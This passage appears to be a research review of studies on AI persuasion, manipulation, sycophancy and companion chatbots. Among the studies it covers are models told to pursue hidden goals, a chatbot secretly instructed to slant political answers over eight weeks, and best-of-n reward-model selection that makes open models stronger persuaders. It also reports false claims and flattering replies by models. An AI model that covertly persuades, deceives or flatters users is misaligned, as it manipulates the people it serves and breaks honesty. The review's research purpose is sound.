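Many researchers now replace the formulas with language models that simulate people reading posts, arguing and reporting their opinions. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for building such simulated societies. One of its case studies draws on earlier work by Mou and colleagues, who simulated Twitter debates about the MeToo movement, abortion rights and Black Lives Matter. Each simulation had 1,000 users based on real participants. Language models simulated the 300 most influential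 users, and simple opinion formulas governed the other 700. Over a simulated week, the average opinion correlated with the real one at 0.72, 0.76 and 0.61 in the best versions, compared with 0.48, 0.73 and 0.45 in the best simulations that used formulas alone.

The language models matched individual people less well than their accuracy suggests. They took the same side as the real user in 90% to 97% of cases, but scored only 0.34 to 0.37 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that also counts success with the less common answers. In a group where 97% of people support a movement, a program that always answered "support" would be 97% accurate but score only about 0.33 on F1 averaged over support, neutrality and opposition. In the simulation, influential users also affect ordinary ones but not the other way round, so it leaves out half of the feedback loop.

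Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on topics such as a universal basic income, had them read three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six language models then each simulated every participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and initial opinion. Five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. GPT-5-Mini's errors averaged out to only 0.01 points on the five-point scale, yet it typically missed an individual's final opinion by 0.82 points.

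All six models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and overused the neutral answer. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. When the models had to generate the initial opinions from the personal details alone, their final opinions were wrong too.

Simulated people may also agree too easily. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) reports that Chuang and colleagues found that language-model agents drifted towards accurate information and consensus whatever character they played. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that the agents split into camps only when their instructions told them to favour evidence for what they already believed. A researcher could therefore produce consensus or division by rewording a prompt. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*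 (2026) adds that such agents generally avoid intense conflict and that some models are more sycophantic than others. Researchers often treat the underlying models as interchangeable, but *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) disputes this because language models bring their own opinions.

Comparing two simulated groups removes some of these errors. If agents drift towards the middle equally with and without a new feed, the drift cancels out, but the comparison does not correct for agents reacting to the feed differently from people. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), in which a feed led agents to use more similar words, therefore limits its causal claims to the artificial system. It also counts each run as one observation, because thousands of posts from the same run are not independent evidence. *GenAI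 as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) likewise presents its results as hypotheses to test in experiments with people.

A simulation is circular when the same language model plays both the assistant and the user. In three of the four settings that Williams and colleagues used, Llama was trained to please users played by Llama, so some of the tactics it learned may work better on Llama than on people.

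Simulations become less accurate when they run for many rounds. Pohl and colleagues got their best results when the models started from real opinions, but only the first round can start that way. The second starts from the models' own answers, which already include too many neutral ones, and each later round carries over the errors of the one before. They call this simulation drift. The effects of a feedback loop can take many rounds to appear, and by then the simulated people may no longer resemble the people they represent.

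## Experiments with single conversations

Experiments with real participants measure how people react instead of relying on a modeller's assumptions. In a typical design, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for about ten minutes and then rate it again. A control group talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. Researchers report the average difference between the groups in points on that scale (pp). Because an effect of 10 pp is an average, it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone may have moved from 45 to 55, or one person in five may have moved 50 points while the rest stayed where they were.

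### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each participant of an assigned position, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants moved about 9.4 percentage points towards that position compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

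Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training on text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the predicted gain from training a model with 100 times the computing used for the largest current models.

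For their own post-training, the researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of two freely available Llama models from Meta. The effect of the smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 pp to 9 pp and matched that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 pp. A campaign group could therefore build a strong persuader without using a large AI company's service or being subject to its safeguards.

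The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion.

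Many of the claims were wrong, which makes this less like rational persuasion than it sounds. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points. It would use about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

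The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In their wider data, inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Even so, 22 claims in nine minutes leave a user less than 25 seconds to check each one, which may be too little time even if the claims could be checked in principle.

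### The debate on personalisation

Campaigns could also give a chatbot personal data about each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. They added the participant's initial rating and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on data that included people's age, gender and politics, and used the same data to select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 percentage point.

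*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages customised to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found across four studies that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar results by Matz and colleagues and suggest that researchers disagree partly because they define personalisation differently.

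The format may also explain some of the conflict. An advertisement cannot respond to its reader, so matching it to a personality changes what that reader gets. In a conversation, people raise their own objections, and a chatbot can answer them without knowing anything else about the person, so personal data adds less. This explanation assumes that conversation itself increases persuasion, which is also disputed. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

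None of these studies gave a model the kind of information that a companion app collects. Nine facts about someone's background and politics reveal much less than months of confidences about money, health and family. The small effect of personalisation is good evidence about ordinary political targeting, but an assistant with a long memory could have a larger effect.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

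People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 US presidential election and around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans discussed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with the model. They exchanged three rounds of messages with it, and it was instructed to be respectful, keep to facts and adapt its arguments to their political preferences, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

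The conversations changed people's preferences by more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they were especially effective with people who initially opposed the model's candidate, and facts worked better than discussions of personality. The models made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and the inaccuracies were uneven. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), conclude that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what a model knows even with such instructions.

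That comparison with advertisements relies on earlier studies of different advertisements and voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct test with 5,267 people. Researchers randomly assigned them to watch a 30-to-60-second campaign video, chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or receive a placebo. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The video and the chatbot had almost exactly the same effect.

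Both results can be true, because one concerns candidates and the other policies, and the models had different instructions. Still, the experiment that randomly assigned people to a video or a chatbot is better evidence than a comparison across separate studies of which is more persuasive. It does not support the idea that a chatbot is always more persuasive than a good advertisement.

### AI against trained persuaders

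A campaign could also hire people to hold the conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers did not tell those people whether they were talking to a human. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

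In most of the groups, the best human persuader could win £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
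| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead over the debaters runs from 3.1 to 6.1 pp. The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 pp, which could be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 pp in that experiment.

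The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write shorter messages and wait before sending them. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI's messages were about as long and as slow as the debaters', the difference was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

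The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across both human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore attribute much of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. But the restriction changed the length and speed of the AI's replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims. People might also treat a long, instant answer as a sign of expertise, regardless of its content.

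Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The same technique can work for falsehoods more generally, since other experiments have used chatbots both to weaken and to promote belief in conspiracy theories.

Some features of the test favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone communicated in writing, whereas debaters and canvassers mostly practise aloud. Speech would also reduce the AI's speed advantage, because people cannot take in 294 spoken words in a second. The results still apply directly to text messages and online chats, where campaigns already contact many voters.

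### From opinions to money and signatures

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, but the last of these four experiments involved real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence. A pound is a small stake, especially when it is a bonus people have just received, but the stake was the same for the canvassers, who had a much smaller effect.

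A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The two experiments included 14,779 adults in the UK. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, or about 13 and 20 more signers in every hundred people.

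Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies, at 16.2 percentage points. The largest effect, 23.7 points, came from a combined strategy that let the model choose among techniques such as planning the next step with the participant and building up from small commitments. The chatbot increased signatures mainly by getting existing supporters to act, whereas most of the change in opinion occurred among people who had not supported the petition.

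Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and they warn that studies of opinion may reveal little about behaviour. This warning is a little too strong, because with only eight strategies, their correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The first experiment had 15 conditions and a correlation of 0.05, which is better evidence against a strong relationship but does not exclude a moderate one. The reversal in the information strategy's ranking supports the warning more convincingly, because it appeared in direct comparisons.

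### Manipulative tactics and their success

The experiments above mostly measure persuasion, which can be entirely honest. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure process harm by propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and outcome harm by efficacy (how far its conversations change what people believe or do).

Nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India covered public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to promote one option using manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. The control group read cards that also argued for one side. Afterwards, participants could take actions such as signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up a bonus to try a food supplement. The researchers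 revealed at the end that the supplements and investment funds were fictitious.

Another AI model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Some of the replies flagged without such instructions may have been harmless, since a warning about a real danger also appeals to fear.

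Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment studies, the manipulative version was better at strengthening an existing preference but no better at reversing one. In the health studies, it reversed more preferences, while the version not instructed to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening them. The cards in the health studies were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from other people.

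Individual tactics gave mixed results too. Participants changed their beliefs less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged outsiders. No tactic was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. These are correlations within conversations, so the direction of causation is uncertain. A chatbot may try guilt only after a participant has started to resist, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped to persuade them.

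Results also differed between participants in India and those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on American voters could therefore miss how it affects Indian patients. Another weakness of the efficacy measure is that it counts every change of mind, including those that good arguments produced.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of giving an AI system a harmful goal. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, a harmful option might be a nonexistent product or one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o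 for at least ten turns and rated them again.

One version of GPT-4o had instructions to help the user, another had a secret goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the purchase decisions, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful version, 61.4% with the secret goal and 59.6% with the goal and the tactics. For the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase rates, but the paper's effect sizes fit 28.3% and 61.4%.

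The hidden goal therefore accounted for most of the harm, and adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only the goal. But with about 39 people in each group, the difference is roughly six people.

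The effects look much larger than those in the political experiments, but participants had less reason to resist. They were choosing among unbranded, made-up products for an imaginary user, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The comparison between the three versions still suggests, as the Google DeepMind studies do, that a safety filter that searches replies for guilt trips and false deadlines could miss an adviser that calmly recommends the wrong product.

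### Flattery after a quarrel

A chatbot with no hidden goal can also distort someone's judgment by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's members had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average.

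Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a scale from 1 to 7 than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger for imagined disputes, with differences of 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair.

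In the live conversations, people rated the flattering version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore reinforce the flattery. Labeling replies as AI-generated would not help much. In one experiment, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted its source less than those who were told it came from a person, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

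In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay on these results, Tappin asks what the flattering chatbot should be compared with. The critical version in one experiment was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would otherwise have consulted an adviser like that, and the strangers on Reddit are an unusual standard for the same reason. Many would have talked to a friend or a spouse, who might have taken their side even more eagerly than the chatbot did. Tappin, who also worked on the political persuasion experiments, accepts that flattery had an effect compared with criticism, but objects to concluding that using such a chatbot leaves people worse off than they would have been without it.

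As with recommendation feeds, the measured effect of a chatbot can depend on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two conversation groups and did not fall in the others, so the chatbot looked helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. It might have looked worse compared with time with friends or family, which the experiment did not include.

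The right comparison depends on the decision. A parent deciding whether a teenager should confide in a chatbot needs to know what the teenager would do instead. A company choosing between two versions of its chatbot needs to compare those versions, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues did. But the company is unlikely to release a version that condemns its users, so it would want to compare flattery with a fair and tactful reply. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Their experiment therefore cannot separate how much flattery made people more certain from how much criticism made them less certain.

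### Paid participants and fading effects

Most of these participants received money for a conversation they had not sought out. In the comparison with human experts, the median political conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time for an unpaid voter to spend arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Tappin points out that attention may matter more than persuasiveness. If 40 in 100 voters watch an advertisement that moves them 2 pp, while only 2 in 100 finish a chat that moves them 10 pp, the advertisement shifts the average voter by 0.8 pp and the chatbot by 0.2 pp.

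Using AI at all may also hurt a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. People considered contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than contact by a human, and trusted the organisation behind it less. The researchers did not find a similarly consistent drop in people's willingness to take part. However, participants were responding to imagined encounters, and might act differently if they received a real message.

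Researchers usually assigned the topics, and in part of the *Science* study they chose issues with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or a family inheritance may have a much firmer view. But a person who seeks advice may be more open to it than the participants in the voter study, who had just learned that the AI would try to persuade them.

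The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* remained after more than a month. The longest follow-up was in the comparison with human experts, where researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to a statistically undetectable 0.4 pp. In the charity experiment, when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

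## Trials over weeks and experiments on live feeds

In a single-conversation experiment, researchers ensure that the conversation takes place. In ordinary use, people may never mention the subject that a chatbot's owner cares about, and they may stop using the chatbot if it keeps raising that subject. But they may trust a chatbot they have used for weeks more than one they first use in a survey. Longer trials can test which of these effects matters more.

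### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and secretly instructed it to argue with some of its users. The service offered web search, voice and file uploads, as ChatGPT does, and ran on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants for tasks such as planning a trip, which gave them time to get used to the service.

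The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with the hidden instruction.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation as part of the final survey.

The chatbot's instruction was to argue against each participant's earlier view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences of argument where they fitted, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and because many everyday subjects lead to it. They paid participants for each week with at least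 ten conversations.

They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the service's daily summary and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the policy mentioned at least once, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations. The chatbot would have had even fewer chances to raise other political subjects, since only 0.3% of conversations on the service were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

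The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden instruction by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Among 50 million chatbot users, that interval would range from 800,000 votes away from the side the chatbot argued to 1.85 million towards it. The trial therefore rules out a shift close to 21 points, but not one large enough to decide a close election.

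Some participants seem to have noticed the persuasion. Compared with the control group, the stealth group was more likely to say the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. However, they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payments may have kept use from falling, so it is unclear whether a company that tried this would lose customers.

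### Why the effect was so small

One explanation is that the arguments reached too few people. Some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side, so the 60% figure overstates how many people met a persuasive argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation containing such an argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people it reached in this way, the effect on them was

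0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If low reach were the whole explanation, the people the arguments reached would have moved by 0.36 SD, like those who had the open conversation, and the stealth group's average would have been about 0.18 SD. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per stealth conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition did not make up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but the effect on them was no larger.

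Timing explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This estimate is rough, because people who had such conversations just before the survey may differ from the rest. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to find out how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the initial effect of the hidden arguments was so small. The gap might have been narrower by then, once the effect of the open conversation had also had time to fade.

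The models themselves were persuasive enough in a separate test, where a single conversation with DeepSeek moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 SD and one with Claude moved them by 0.82 SD. In a pilot during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot to tell some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. They paid everyone to discuss the subject. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. About 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later, and no effect was detectable after nine weeks.

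The influence in the pilot was also hidden, yet its immediate effect was about five times that of the main trial. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. A company could instead slant its answers to people who raise the subject themselves. Few users bring up politics, but everyone who asks a chatbot which phone to buy or which loan to take out has raised the subject of a purchase. The main result is therefore more reassuring about elections than about commercial advice.

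Velez and colleagues list reasons their study could overstate or understate the effect of persuasion in ordinary use. They studied one policy on which opinions should be easy to change, and their payments and suggested topics created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But they kept the instruction restrained, did not train the models to persuade and did not give them slanted sources. Participants had also used the service for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

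### The dispute over laboratory and field results

Even before this trial, some researchers doubted that laboratory results would carry over to politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues, much as Tappin does, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest given that the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

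*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. Even if each of them moved 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average across all 100,000 would move by only 0.02 to 0.03 points.

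Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But these advertisements were not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience. But OpenAI can only report the operations it detects, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to detect.

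*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, also gives more weight to the real-world record than to experiments. It places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and capturing attention. However, Linch suspects that experiments understate what the models can do, because researchers follow ethical limits that a dishonest operator would ignore. In a covert Reddit experiment, for instance, GPT-4o seems to have changed minds more effectively than OpenAI's own test of its arguments would suggest.

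A determined company could also go further than Velez and colleagues did by training a chatbot to persuade instead of only instructing it, although in the short experiments such training helped commercial models much less than freely available ones. It could also push a general political leaning across many topics, which would create more opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues reply that this would also give outside auditors more chances to notice the slant, since a hidden instruction has to show up in what the chatbot writes.

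Growing use of chatbots could also increase the effect, but the reach calculation suggests that the average effect would have been only 0.07 SD even if the hidden arguments had reached everyone in the stealth group instead of about half. Growth would matter more if many people started choosing to have long political conversations with chatbots, because such conversations move opinions in the laboratory.

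The laboratory and field results do not contradict each other. Laboratory experiments measure how a persuasive conversation affects the person who has it, while the stealth trial measured what happens when a company gives its chatbot a political goal and does nothing more. People trying to protect an election mainly need the stealth trial's result, but it is a poor guide to how long conversations affect a lonely user who confides in a chatbot every night.

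### Loneliness, dependence and memory

Attachment to a chatbot is unlikely to develop in ten minutes, so the trials that study it last longer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person both a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

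The randomly assigned conditions most clearly affected how long people used the system. People used the text version for about 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the expressive voice for 6.2. Those with a free choice of topic also talked for longer than those with set topics.

At equal levels of daily use, people who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics. These comparisons are weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, which the assignment had changed. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is keener than most of the text group,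 whereas someone who talks to the expressive voice for six minutes is typical of the expressive-voice group. Comparing the two brings back some of the differences between people that random assignment was meant to remove.

The most worrying finding is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Heavy use may have caused this, but the finding is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign amounts of use at random. For example, someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

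The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a comparison without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.45 SD or larger. It is evidence against dramatic harm or benefit, but it could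 easily have missed changes as small as those in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also believed it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health did not follow this pattern. Word-game players who attributed humanlike qualities to the games also tended to report a greater effect on their social lives, so part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

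Other trials used different comparisons. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review by De Freitas (2026), reports that daily conversations with a companion relieved loneliness throughout a week, but the relief did not build up from day to day. In another experiment, texting with a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person, although participants had briefly met that person beforehand. A third found that a wellness companion improved students' well-being over six weeks, compared with students without the app. The three results are compatible if a companion is better than nothing but worse than another person.

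In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received neither. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalisation made a detectable difference to these changes.

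The chatbot's memory may have led people to disclose more. The number of personal details in users' messages rose faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation, yet the memory group did not describe its conversations as more intimate. If this finding is confirmed, people may disclose more than they realise to a chatbot that remembers them. But the analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed statistical significance.

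Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes that all three groups shared to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how people would have changed if they had spent the time thinking about their relationships and answering the same surveys without a chatbot. The effect of personalisation is also hard to isolate. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined than the third group to follow the chatbot's advice, even though the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. This was probably due to the extra instructions on how to personalise rather than any knowledge of the user.

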